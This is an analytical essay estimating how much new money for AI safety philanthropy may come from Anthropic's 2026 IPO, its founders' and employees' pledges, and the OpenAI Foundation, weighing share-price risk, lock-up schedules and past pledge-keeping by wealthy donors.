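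The money in the investor row may not be new. An investor who already counts as an AI safety philanthropist is probably already giving, so some of the $34bn could pay for grants that the field would have received anyway. The estimate is also likely to err in the other direction, because the author leaves out AI safety donations that seem useless or badly chosen, which a plain count of grants would include.

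In March the same author had guessed that about 10% of Anthropic would go to longtermist giving, a broader category than AI safety, and multiplied this by a company value of $1tn to get $100bn. By July the author had lowered the percentage to 7%, but the company value used had risen to $1.5tn, so the result was still about $100bn. At 10% it would have been $150bn. The percentage may have dropped partly because the July estimate covers a narrower category. Anthropic's sale of new shares to investors, which reduced the percentages held by founders and staff, may also have contributed.

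The author calls the March numbers "wild guesses" and tells readers not to defer to the July ones. In another post this spring, the author put the total available for AI safety at about $100bn and mentioned that another "reasonable person" thought it was about $40bn. The two had not yet debated the difference.

Spending 10% of $105bn each year would provide $10.5bn annually, and spending 5% would provide about $5.3bn. Spending 1.5%, the top of Reich's range, would provide $1.6bn, which would still roughly double what the field gets today.

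The author doesn't expect donors to spend the fortune at anything like 10% a year in the near term. The spring post predicted that AI safety giving would reach only about $2bn a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares, which the July post said was very likely by June 2027. The author would invest most of the fortune and later spend it on computing power for much more capable AI systems to do safety research. If total donations keep growing 1.6-fold each year, as the July post says they recently have, they will reach about $4.1bn in 2028.

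### How much the forecasts support each other

Put side by side, the three calculations seem to agree that a great deal of money is coming.

| Input | Ransohoff, May | Chuzeville, July | LessWrong post, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220bn | $221.5bn | Not counted |
| Founders' share of Anthropic | 13% | About 11% (implied) | 10% |
| Employees' charitable money | $60bn | $10.9bn | About $140bn, if Anthropic is worth $900bn |
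| Result | $37bn to $100bn a year for all causes | $6.84bn a year for AI safety from 2028 | 7% of Anthropic for AI safety, over any period |

Much of this agreement exists because one estimate borrows from another. Chuzeville set out to narrow down Ransohoff's estimate, and he values the OpenAI stake almost identically. His own total is $311bn, and it rises to $360bn, close to Ransohoff's $370bn, only when he uses Ransohoff's figure for Anthropic's employees. He points this out and warns that the match does not confirm his yearly figure.

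The forecasts differ widely where they rely on the forecasters' own guesses. The highest estimate of the employees' charitable money is about 13 times the lowest, and the employees are the group that matters most in the LessWrong calculation.

The two forecasts also differ on how much the founders will give. The LessWrong author expects 17% of the founders' shares to fund good AI safety work, which is about 21% of what they have pledged. That share of Chuzeville's $78.3bn is less than $17bn. In Chuzeville's model, the founders give that much in four and a half years and then continue at the same rate. A rising share price or a broader view of which safety work is good could close the gap.

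All three forecasts also depend on Anthropic's share price, and two of them on OpenAI's as well. The companies sell similar products and need investors to stay confident about the same technology. If OpenAI gained at Anthropic's expense, its gain would partly offset the loss in Ransohoff's and Chuzeville's forecasts, but not in the LessWrong estimate, which includes no OpenAI money. If investors lost faith in AI companies generally, all three forecasts would fail together, so the three provide little more evidence than one would.

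Donors' actions would provide better evidence. The OpenAI Foundation's grants over the next year will show whether it is on track to spend 5% of its assets or is staying below 1%. Another strong indicator will be how much Anthropic's employees move into donor-advised funds once they can sell their shares, and how much of that money reaches working charities.

Despite these weaknesses, funding would need very little new money to grow. If existing funders keep giving the same dollar amount, the 2028 total will outpace inflation if new donors add $80m to $110m a year, less than 2% of Chuzeville's $6.84bn. Even if every existing funder stopped, about $2bn a year from new donors would be enough, or roughly half a percent of Ransohoff's $370bn.

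Funding would still grow even if these forecasts were several times too high. The main danger is that new donors give little while existing funders cut back, and a fall in AI shares could cause both at once. The LessWrong author estimated in March that well over half of longtermist donors' wealth was already in Anthropic shares.

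## What AI company shares will be worth when donors can sell

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a record initial public offering (IPO). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth $1.5tn and the founders' pledge was worth $112bn, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Over the next two weeks, the pledge's value ranged from $100bn to $168bn. The $68bn difference is at least 35 times what all funders will give to AI safety this year. Most of the shares cannot be sold yet, so AI safety grants in 2028 depend much more on the share price over the next two years than on today's price.

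### The listing

If $112bn is 80% of the founders' equity, they own about $140bn of shares, or 9.3% of the company. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) supports this, reporting that each of the seven now has more than $20bn. Ransohoff's 13% is therefore too high, and the LessWrong post's 10% was closer. At a $1.5tn valuation, 13% puts the pledge at $156bn, $44bn too much.

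Employees hold around 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives their total value as $232bn, about 16% of the company, whereas the LessWrong post assumed 25%. The press figures may leave out shares that employees already own outright or have given away, but the company's filing also suggests a figure below 25%. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could sell up to 10% of their locked holdings from the first day, or about 315 million shares. The whole group therefore has roughly 3.15 billion shares, or 17% of the company. If the post's other guesses are right, employees would then pay for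 about $33bn of good AI safety work at the offer price, instead of $53bn.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). The founders' pledge is about 7.5% of the company, and the new public benefit fund is 5%. If the 20% includes both, about 7.5% is left for employees' donations and the company's matching gifts. That would be worth $112bn at the offer price, close to the $100bn that Ransohoff's estimate implies at the same valuation.

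News reports give different values for Anthropic because they count shares differently. Some count only the roughly 13 billion shares already issued. The $1.5tn figure also appears to include shares Anthropic will issue later for options, awards and convertible notes. Cameron's report that the value fell from over $2tn to $1.27tn on the first day seems to mix the two counts, since the share price fell only 13% between the opening trade and the close.

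Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since the IPO. It fell 9% to $88.30 on the second day (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The following week it dropped below the offer price, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 4 December the shares hit a new high and then lost almost 8% within minutes, according to a Chinese market bulletin (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*). The values below scale the $1.5tn and the $112bn by the share price.

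| Date | Share price | Company value | Founders' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.50tn | $112bn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.02tn | $150bn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.76tn | $131bn |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $1.60tn | $119bn |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.33tn | $100bn |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92tn | $144bn |
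| 4 December, high | $124.17 | $2.24tn | $168bn |
| 4 December, 9:47 in New York | $114.44 | $2.07tn | $154bn |

### When staff and founders can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch found this schedule in the prospectus, with the shares valued at $114.44.

| Date | Shares that holders may sell | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | 315m (staff, consultants and non-founder directors) | $36bn |
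| 15 December | 303m | $35bn |
| 5 January | 303m | $35bn |
| 19 January | 353m | $40bn |
| 2 February | 353m | $40bn |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7bn | $195bn |
| In stages after later results | about 12.2bn | $1.4tn |

Nearly four fifths of the locked shares are in the last row of the table, so they unlock last. MarketWatch expects the releases to continue over the next year until holders can sell everything, which should include the founders' shares. Many employees can't sell most of their shares before spring 2027, according to Pollard, and they can't give them away before then either.

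The founders had no part in the first-day release, but they sold nearly $2bn of shares in the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That is 1.4% of what they own, and about as much as the field of AI safety will receive this year. They could give some of that money away now, whatever happens to the share price.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruistic donors, thinks people worry too much about lock-ups themselves. Everyone knows the terms in advance, so a lock-up delays donations by a predictable amount. But nobody knows what the share price will be when it ends, and Dickens considers this by far the biggest uncertainty about the new money. A forecast should therefore estimate Anthropic's value on the day donors can sell, with a wide range, rather than use its value on the day of the listing.

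Share prices can change a lot in a few months. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, listed about six months before Anthropic, and its shares had "fallen sharply" by early November, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

The end of the lock-up could also lower the price. Fund manager Michael Kramer points out in his MarketWatch analysis that Anthropic sold only about 8.4% of its issued shares in the offering. By 2 February, the number of shares available to trade will have more than doubled. Kramer expects the extra supply to push the price down if holders sell.

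The early releases probably have little effect on the price, because investors know the schedule and can allow for it in advance. Traders also exchanged 857 million shares on the first day, well over twice the size of any release before the annual results. The 1.7 billion shares due after those results will be harder for the market to absorb. The price has risen about 30% since Kramer's article, but this is weak evidence about the argument because none of the later releases had happened by 4 December.

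### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI is still private, so its shares have no daily market price. Fortune (2026) gave its latest valuation in June as $852bn, which makes the Foundation's 26% stake worth about $222bn. Olson's lower figure of $130bn probably dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The $222bn figure may also be out of date, since it depends on what a few large investors agreed to pay in a private sale. Fortune also mentioned reports that private buyers were less interested in OpenAI's shares than in Anthropic's.

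OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. If it lists in the second half of the year with the usual lock-up of about six months, the Foundation couldn't sell on the open market until 2028. Chuzeville's model also has the Foundation's money arriving in 2028, so a delay of even a few months would push much of it past 2028, the year used to judge whether funding is flat.

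The stake's value matters less for the Foundation than for Anthropic's founders, at least for now. The Foundation's estimated $250m of AI safety grants in 2026 is about 0.1% of its $222bn stake. If OpenAI lost half its value, the Foundation could keep up those grants by spending 0.2% of its assets a year. A crash would matter much more if people were counting on the $3.17bn a year in Chuzeville's forecast.

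### Donors who would lose money together

Most of the large current and expected donors have money in Anthropic or OpenAI. They include Anthropic's founders and staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so as not to profit from it. Tallinn, who has long funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

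Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for 71% of the 2026 total in Manifund's figures. Coefficient's money is safer than the rest of that share might be, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Coefficient doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price alone. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI, so its shares would probably fall too if AI shares crashed. Astralis is less exposed because it refuses money from major AI companies and their staff.

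Suppose four donors each have a 20% chance of losing most of their wealth over the next two years. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all four lose it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If they all own shares that rise and fall together, the chance is 20%, which is 125 times higher. The average amount they can expect to give is the same in both cases, but a research organisation that loses one of them as a funder is much less likely to find a replacement among the other three if their shares fall together.

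AI shares often move together. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% at one point on their second day of trading as investors sold AI shares generally (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). A fall in Anthropic's shares can also lower the price of other AI shares. The venture investor Jack Selby, quoted in EconoTimes, warned before the listing that a poor result could hurt confidence in AI shares and that later lock-up expiries could add to a wider fall. If so, the sales that free up money for Anthropic's donors could reduce what the OpenAI Foundation gets for its shares.

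Competition between the companies, by contrast, can raise the value of one as another loses ground. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter, when it struggled against OpenAI and others. But a gain for the OpenAI Foundation would replace little of the AI safety funding lost if the founders' shares fell, because in Chuzeville's model each dollar the Foundation owns leads to much less of that funding.

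### What happened to grants after earlier crashes

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held most of its wealth in Hewlett-Packard, the company David Packard co-founded, and in Agilent, which Hewlett-Packard spun off. When technology shares crashed after 2000, the foundation's assets fell from roughly $13bn at the end of 1999 to under $5bn at the end of 2002. Its grants fell about as steeply, from around $600m in 2000 to around $200m in 2003, and it cut about half its staff. This happened even though the money already belonged to charity and nobody had broken a promise, because the foundation had kept too much of it in shares of related companies.

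A donor-advised fund that keeps its Anthropic shares runs the same risk, as does the nonprofit that now owns Moskovitz and Tuna's stake. Losing staff is a further problem, because rebuilding a team of grantmakers takes longer than a share price takes to recover.

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised $1bn to United Nations causes in 1997, to be paid from his Time Warner shares at $100m a year. Time Warner merged with the internet company AOL in 2001. The combined company's shares then lost most of their value, and Turner lost most of his fortune. He kept the promise but spread the payments over well over ten years, rather than the ten he had planned. The United Nations Foundation, which he had set up to spend the gift, received less each year than planned and relied more on other donors.

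Turner had promised a fixed number of dollars, whereas Anthropic's founders have promised a percentage of their wealth, which gives recipients less protection. If their shares fell by 80%, the founders could keep their promise by giving away 80% of what remained, and recipients would still get only a fifth of the money they had expected. Turner's fixed promise was safer for the United Nations because he had other wealth to draw on and more time to pay. A donor with nearly everything in one company couldn't offer the same protection.

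AI safety organisations would also find it harder to replace a lost donor than the United Nations Foundation did, because many other donors would have lost money in the same crash. FTX's collapse was easier to absorb in this respect because it left Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune largely intact.

### Whether Anthropic's shares could become worthless

Dickens thinks forecasts should include a substantial chance that Anthropic's shareholders end up with nothing. Dickens argues that even an optimist should put this chance at 10% to 20%, and that the base rate for company failure suggests something like 50%. Dickens made the argument before the listing and didn't say which companies the 50% was based on or what period it covered.

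A base rate of 50% is reasonable for young companies in general, but many of those never find enough customers, and Anthropic has. It reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0bn, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Mowshowitz finds in the company's filing that it took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had $131bn on hand before the listing. The offering and a private sale of shares then raised another $119.5bn, though some of that went to shareholders who were selling. Anthropic therefore won't run out of money before spring.

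The longer-term risk is larger. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $800bn of computing power, more than three times all the cash it could have after the listing. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, pointed out to Cameron that Anthropic has only just started making an operating profit, on thin margins. The investment analyst David Trainer called the business model "terribly unprofitable", which is hard to reconcile with the positive cash flow. Still, the computing contracts could become a serious burden if revenue stopped growing.

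The shares could also lose most of their value even if the company survived, as happened with Hewlett-Packard and AOL Time Warner. At $114.44 a share, investors are paying about 30 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If growth stalled and investors would pay only five times revenue, the price would fall by about 84%, even if Anthropic were making a profit.

A standard model of share prices gives rough odds if we assume that the shares have no expected gain and an annual volatility of 70%, which is plausible for a young technology company.

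| Fall from today's price | Chance after six months | Chance after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 12% | 42% |
| At least 80% | 0.1% | 13% |

These numbers probably understate the risk. Anthropic's price moved 9% on one day and 16% on another in its first two weeks, which suggests higher volatility than the model assumes, and real markets crash more often than it implies. The 13% is within Dickens's range of 10% to 20%, but it is the chance of a severe loss, not a total one. Even 10% looks too high for a total loss by the end of 2028, given how much cash and revenue the company has.

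Donors who sell promptly face much less of this risk than those who hold their shares for years. The LessWrong author's plan to invest most of the fortune would leave it exposed for the whole period if the money stayed in Anthropic shares.

Even a severe fall in share prices wouldn't by itself stop funding from growing. If the shares lost 80% of their current value, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $31bn. If they paid out 10% of that each year and put 4% of the payout into AI safety, they would add about $124m a year. Total funding would then grow if existing funders kept giving what they give now, but a 10% cut by Coefficient would cancel most of that increase.

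### Whether money would be worth more after a crash

Dickens would welcome the collapse of the AI industry, despite the lost donations, because it would probably delay dangerous AI. Researchers would have more time, and each remaining dollar might achieve more because fewer donors would be left to fund the best work. Losing half the money could be a good trade for an extra decade to prepare, a benefit that a forecast of total dollars would not capture.

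The same reasoning can justify holding AI shares. If money is most useful when AI is advancing fastest, a donor should want to be richest in those years, and AI shares are likely to do well then. Investors call this mission hedging. It fits the LessWrong post's plan to spend most of the money later. Someone who thinks money will be more useful after a crash should instead sell AI shares as soon as possible.

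Both arguments assume that Anthropic's share price follows the progress of AI, and it might not. Anthropic could lose its customers to OpenAI or to the Chinese rivals that Tsoukalas considers a possible threat. Investors could also decide that AI models are too cheap to be very profitable, even as the models improve. Donors to AI safety would then lose much of their wealth while the risks they wanted to reduce kept growing, and they would have no extra time to make up for the loss.

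## Whether pledged money is given

Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges at any time. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing calls the seven pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves their timing, amounts and recipients open. By contrast, at least some of the employees who pledged shares under Anthropic's donation match made legally binding commitments. Staff will therefore probably give a larger share of what they pledged than the founders will.

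### How binding the promises are

According to the filing, the founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropy. In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of 80% of their wealth, which is nearly the same amount as long as almost all of that wealth is Anthropic shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders can keep the pledge by giving to working charities, but also by moving shares into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. The founders named no recipient, so no charity would have an obvious claim to the money even if the pledge were irrevocable.

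Founders of other companies often keep their shares because they would lose votes by giving them away. Anthropic's founders, however, jointly own a company that controls 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and each founder stays a member of it by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. They could give away the other 98% and still help decide how that company votes.

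Promises made under the staff match are firmer. One Anthropic employee has written that they made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most the match covered. They also expect to give away most of the other half, but nobody could enforce that, and outsiders can't add up such intentions.

Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have publicly committed to donating at least 10% of their income to effective charities by signing the Giving What We Can Pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that this pledge isn't legally binding either.

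Anthropic has already moved 846.8 million shares into its public benefit fund, so this money is more than a pledge. But the company owns the fund and hasn't said when it will start paying out. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share, 33 cents above the high of 4 December.

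### How the staff match works

An employee first pledges part of a grant of shares or options. Anthropic used to match pledges of up to half of a grant, adding three shares for every one the employee gave. For people hired from 2025 on, it matches up to a quarter of a grant, one for one. Employees who joined under the old terms appear to have kept them. The new terms greatly reduce what charities can get from the same grant.

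| | Hired under the old terms | Hired from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares granted | 100 | 100 |
| Most the employee can pledge for the match | 50 | 25 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150 | 25 |
| Total for charity | 200 | 50 |
| Shares the employee keeps | 50 | 75 |

The pledged shares then go to a US charity, often a donor-advised fund, and can't go to political campaigns. The employee who pledged half now thinks the pledge may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good than the match and the tax savings.

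Anthropic pays its part in non-voting Class N shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says these generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A donor-advised fund should therefore be able to sell matched shares at the normal market price.

The lock-up also delays the fund's sales. For most shareholders it lasts up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, but it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. If a donor-advised fund holds its shares on the same terms as the staff, it can sell small amounts from December and most of them by late spring. Some pledged stock won't reach a fund or be matched before then.

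Once the fund has sold, the employee recommends charities and the organisation that runs the fund sends the money. This last step has no deadline.

Employees have pledged about $23bn of stock, which would bring in roughly $53bn of matching shares, according to a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes quotes. Those figures are based on a price of $95 a share. At the offer price, the pledges and match total about $66bn, well below the $112bn implied by Anthropic's statement that 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, which suggests that about 65% of the pledged stock gets the old three-for-one terms.

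The estimate also casts doubt on the LessWrong forecast, which assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their shares. At the offer price, the $23bn of pledges is worth $20bn, less than a tenth of the $232bn that staff hold according to press reports. One or both of the press figures may leave out shares that employees have already given away, but the amount given away would have to be very large to close the gap.

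The match gives employees a strong reason to give what they pledged. If someone on the old terms backed out of giving $1m, charities would lose $4m. Anthropic has also begun to account for the match. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg, reported that the figures the company showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving. The company pays in shares, so its other shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller percentage.

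### What signers of the Giving Pledge have done

The usual evidence on whether donors keep their pledges comes from the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away at least half of their wealth while alive or at death. People in effective altruism often say that only 36% of the original signers who have died kept the promise.

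*The Giving Pledge at 15* found that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died had kept their pledge. The report is by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that wants higher taxes on the rich. Only 14 of the 22 were original signers, though all of them are usually described that way. Because the sample is so small, the underlying rate of kept pledges could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%.

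IPS divided each person's lifetime giving and bequests by the sum of that giving and their final net worth, and counted anyone at 50% or more as having kept the pledge. It counted money given to the donor's own foundation in full. The result therefore overstates what working charities received, since about 80% of what the original signers have given went to private foundations.

The same formula scores people who gave early too low. If a donor with $2bn gives away half and the remaining $1bn then grows to $5bn, the donor scores only 17%, despite having given half of their wealth at the time. Anthropic's founders could also score too low if they give soon and their remaining shares keep rising.

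The report's totals also contain errors or unexplained differences. It counts 8 signers who kept their pledge and 13 who did not, which makes 21, not 22. It says the 22 were worth $43.4bn in total when they died, but puts the 14 original signers among them at $59bn. Some estates were still unresolved, and Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy* says that little public information exists about estates and bequests in general. The true rate could therefore be higher than 36%.

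The living signers are further behind. Among the original American signers, 32 are still billionaires, with $908bn between them. IPS calculates that they would have to give another $367bn to reach half, which implies that they have given about $174bn so far, or 16% of their current wealth and past giving combined. That is roughly a third of what they promised. Laura and John Arnold are the only living original signers who have passed 50%. Most of the others are now much richer than when they signed, despite their giving.

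Young donors may behave differently from the 22 signers who died. They had at most 15 years between signing and death, and some may have left money to a spouse who will give it away later. Anthropic's founders probably have decades to keep their promise. But even if the 22 gave at a low rate because they ran out of time, that is little comfort to anyone who needs grants by 2028, because the living signers have mostly waited to give.

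Founders Pledge, a charity unconnected with the Anthropic founders' promise, is a closer comparison. More than 2,300 entrepreneurs have used it to promise a share of their young companies, 2% on average. According to Bradach, pledged assets exceed $13.6bn, and over $1.9bn has reached nonprofits since 2015. Founders often can't sell shares in a private company for many years, so the gap doesn't measure broken promises. But it suggests that donations can stay fairly modest for a decade even when the total pledged is large.

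### Why rich donors delay

Jeffrey Bradach co-founded Bridgespan, a nonprofit that has advised large donors for 25 years. He reports that American households with at least $500m give about 1.2% of their assets a year, a rate that was about the same in 2023 as in 2017. They gave more in 2023 only because they had become richer. The rate is close to the 1% to 1.5% that Reich used to argue against Ransohoff's forecast.

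Some donors don't want to part with the money, but Bradach thinks many are sincere and still give slowly. They fear public failure, and they worry more about a wasted grant than about a failed investment. Many won't delegate, and some insist on approving expenses as small as $10,000, although they spend at most a day a week on philanthropy. They also doubt that charities can use more money, but refuse to pay for the staff and systems charities would need to use it. Wealth managers usually earn more when clients keep their assets, so they have little reason to encourage faster giving.

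Without a deadline, a donor loses nothing by waiting, and many people wait until they die. An analysis of 2007 tax returns found that bequests from estates worth more than $100m averaged about 100 times the person's annual giving in their last five years. The data are old and leave out money that the donor had moved into a foundation earlier.

Bradach relies largely on conversations with Bridgespan's clients, so he can't say how much each obstacle matters. Still, his account helps predict which Anthropic donors will give first. He finds that giving goes better when donors can commit money before choosing who receives it, as with donor-advised funds. Employees in the match have already committed money this way. The founders mostly haven't, as far as is publicly known. They also have a company to run, whereas the people giving away the largest parts of their fortunes, such as the Arnolds and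 Bill Gates, spend most of their time on it.

Donors with ties to effective altruism may find the choice easier, since they can leave it to specialists such as Coefficient or Longview. But Bradach is struck by how little this approach has spread among the very rich. GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, has directed more than $2.6bn over 15 years, more than half of it from Tuna and Moskovitz.

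### The case against counting on the founders

Marcus Abramovitch, an effective altruist who follows the movement's funding closely, doubts the expected money will arrive. He argued this year that Anthropic's founders had hardly mentioned philanthropy in three years and had distanced themselves from effective altruism, and that people who promise fortunes rarely give them away. He offered an even-odds bet that Dario Amodei will give away less than $1bn before June 2027.

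The claim about silence was too strong, since Amodei set out the pledge in January and the company repeated it in its October filing. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also said on Oprah Winfrey's podcast that the pledge was "in keeping with that mission", meaning the company's social purpose. Abramovitch dismissed this as ordinary public relations, and noted that most billionaires talk about their future giving much more than the Amodeis do.

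The founders' past behaviour is better evidence than their interviews. As a graduate student, Dario Amodei gave $10,000 to GiveWell, probably well over a tenth of his income, and Daniela Amodei is on GiveWell's board. Abramovitch accepted that many of the founders had given to charity before Anthropic existed, but saw this as a small reason to be more hopeful. Giving away a tenth of a student income is weak evidence that someone will give away $16bn, each founder's average share of the pledge at the offer price.

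Abramovitch could easily win the bet even if Amodei intends to keep his whole pledge, so the result won't settle much. Under the lock-up, founders must hold most of their shares until as late as 18 November 2027, although they can sell some around the middle of May. The seven sold nearly $2bn in the offering, or about $280m each if they sold equal amounts. Unless Amodei sold far more than the others or is allowed to give away locked shares, he would have about two weeks after the lock-up ends to reach $1bn.

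Abramovitch also suggested a more useful test, in which the seven founders would together sell $1bn of shares and give away all the proceeds. They have now raised nearly twice that much in cash, so they could do this immediately. According to Pollard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a donation would count towards the pledge without funding AI safety.

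The best argument that pledged money will be given is that people who work on AI feel unusually short of time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to move faster because they see both extreme danger and great promise in what they are building. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, says that people in AI are already giving. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Anthropic's staff can donate through Daffy.

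Urgency probably increases giving more among staff than among founders. Abramovitch expects many Anthropic employees to give significant amounts over the next few years, and recommends adding up their actual donations instead of starting from total wealth. The founders feel the same urgency, but they can also act on it by spending more time and money on the company.

David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that newly rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy. He said Anthropic's donors will follow through eventually, because they have few other uses for so much money. If he is right, the founders could keep their promise and still add very little to AI safety funding in 2028.

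### What a prediction market expects

A small market on Manifold asks how much money from Anthropic shares will have reached charities by the end of 2030, counting employees, founders and the company's match. In May 2026, Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* (2026) gave these odds:

| Total donated by the end of 2030, all causes | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6% |
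| Under $100m | 12% |
| $100m to $1bn | 14% |
| $1bn to $3bn | 16% |
| $3bn to $10bn | 23% |
| $10bn to $30bn | 16% |
| Over $30bn | 13% |

The middle estimate was therefore just over $3bn. Spread over the four years from 2027 to 2030, that is about $750m a year for all causes. AI safety would need between 11% and 15% of it to get the $80m to $110m a year of new money that would keep total funding ahead of inflation.

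These odds deserve little weight. Only about a dozen people had traded, and they did so before Anthropic listed at a much higher value. The market also counts only donations that its creator, Michael Dickens, can verify, and excludes money still in a foundation or donor-advised fund. One trader guessed that the real total would be $5bn but that the market would count only $500m. Another warned against using the market for any real decision.

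The rule about donor-advised funds makes the market more relevant to grants than most estimates of Anthropic's giving are, because a promise of shares, or even a completed transfer into a fund, doesn't pay a researcher.

### How a kept pledge can leave grants flat

If the founders put every pledged share into donor-advised funds as soon as their lock-up ended, they would have kept the pledge in full, but the funds could still pay out nothing in 2028 or any later year. Some donors will hold money back strategically, and others will not have got round to choosing a recipient.

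A founder's donor-advised fund probably pays out less than the average of 20% to 25% a year that Ransohoff cites for such funds. Bradach notes that some accounts stay inactive for years, and that some observers think the largest pay out most slowly. The usual measure of payouts also counts transfers between donor-advised funds as grants, even though no charity has received anything.

The table shows how much the founders' pledge would add to AI safety grants in 2028 under different assumptions. It uses the offer-price value of $112bn and assumes that a tenth of all payouts go to AI safety.

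| Part of the pledge in funds by the start of 2028 | Paid out during 2028 | AI safety grants in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% | $2.8bn |
| 100% | 5% | $560m |
| 100% | 0.5% | $56m |
| 36% | 5% | $202m |
| 5% | 25% | $140m |
| 5% | 5% | $28m |

If existing funders gave the same dollar amount as in 2026, funding would be flat after inflation in the third row, where the founders keep their whole promise, but would grow in the fifth, where they give only a twentieth of what they pledged. Even a payout of 0.5% is higher than the share of its assets that the OpenAI Foundation promised for 2026.

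The lock-up makes the slow cases more likely. Founders who can't sell most of their shares until November 2027 will have about 13 months to set up funds, hire advisers and approve grants before the end of 2028. Employees will have about six months longer, and many have already committed their shares. The $66bn from employees and the match could therefore matter more than the founders' $112bn for AI safety grants in 2028.

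## How much of the new money will go to AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation gave away $7.6m in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026). This year it approved $1bn of grants in about eight months, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But little of the increase has visibly gone to AI safety. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and most of the grants it has described in detail are for medical research or community groups.

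Donors can keep their pledges and pay out quickly without adding much to AI safety funding, because nearly all of them care about other causes too.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The foundation's 2025 grants totalled about $41m, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). They went to 208 US nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Manifund does not count any of these grants as AI safety funding.

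In March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* to spend at least $1bn over the following year on four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, community groups, and "AI resilience". AI safety is only part of the last programme. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs it, describes its four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and studying AI's effects on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the foundation now sees this as "only one part of the puzzle".

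In June, Zaremba's team was finalising more than $130m of resilience grants. If it split the money equally, about $33m would go to keeping models under control. Counting the pandemic and computer security work as AI safety too would raise this to about $98m, but that is generous because some of the pandemic work, such as cleaning indoor air, would be worth doing even if AI didn't exist.

Manifund expects the foundation to make $250m of AI safety grants in 2026, nearly twice what Zaremba announced, and seems to count the whole resilience programme. The estimate could still turn out right, because Zaremba said more grants were coming and the foundation's approvals across all programmes rose from over $750m in late September to $1bn by early December.

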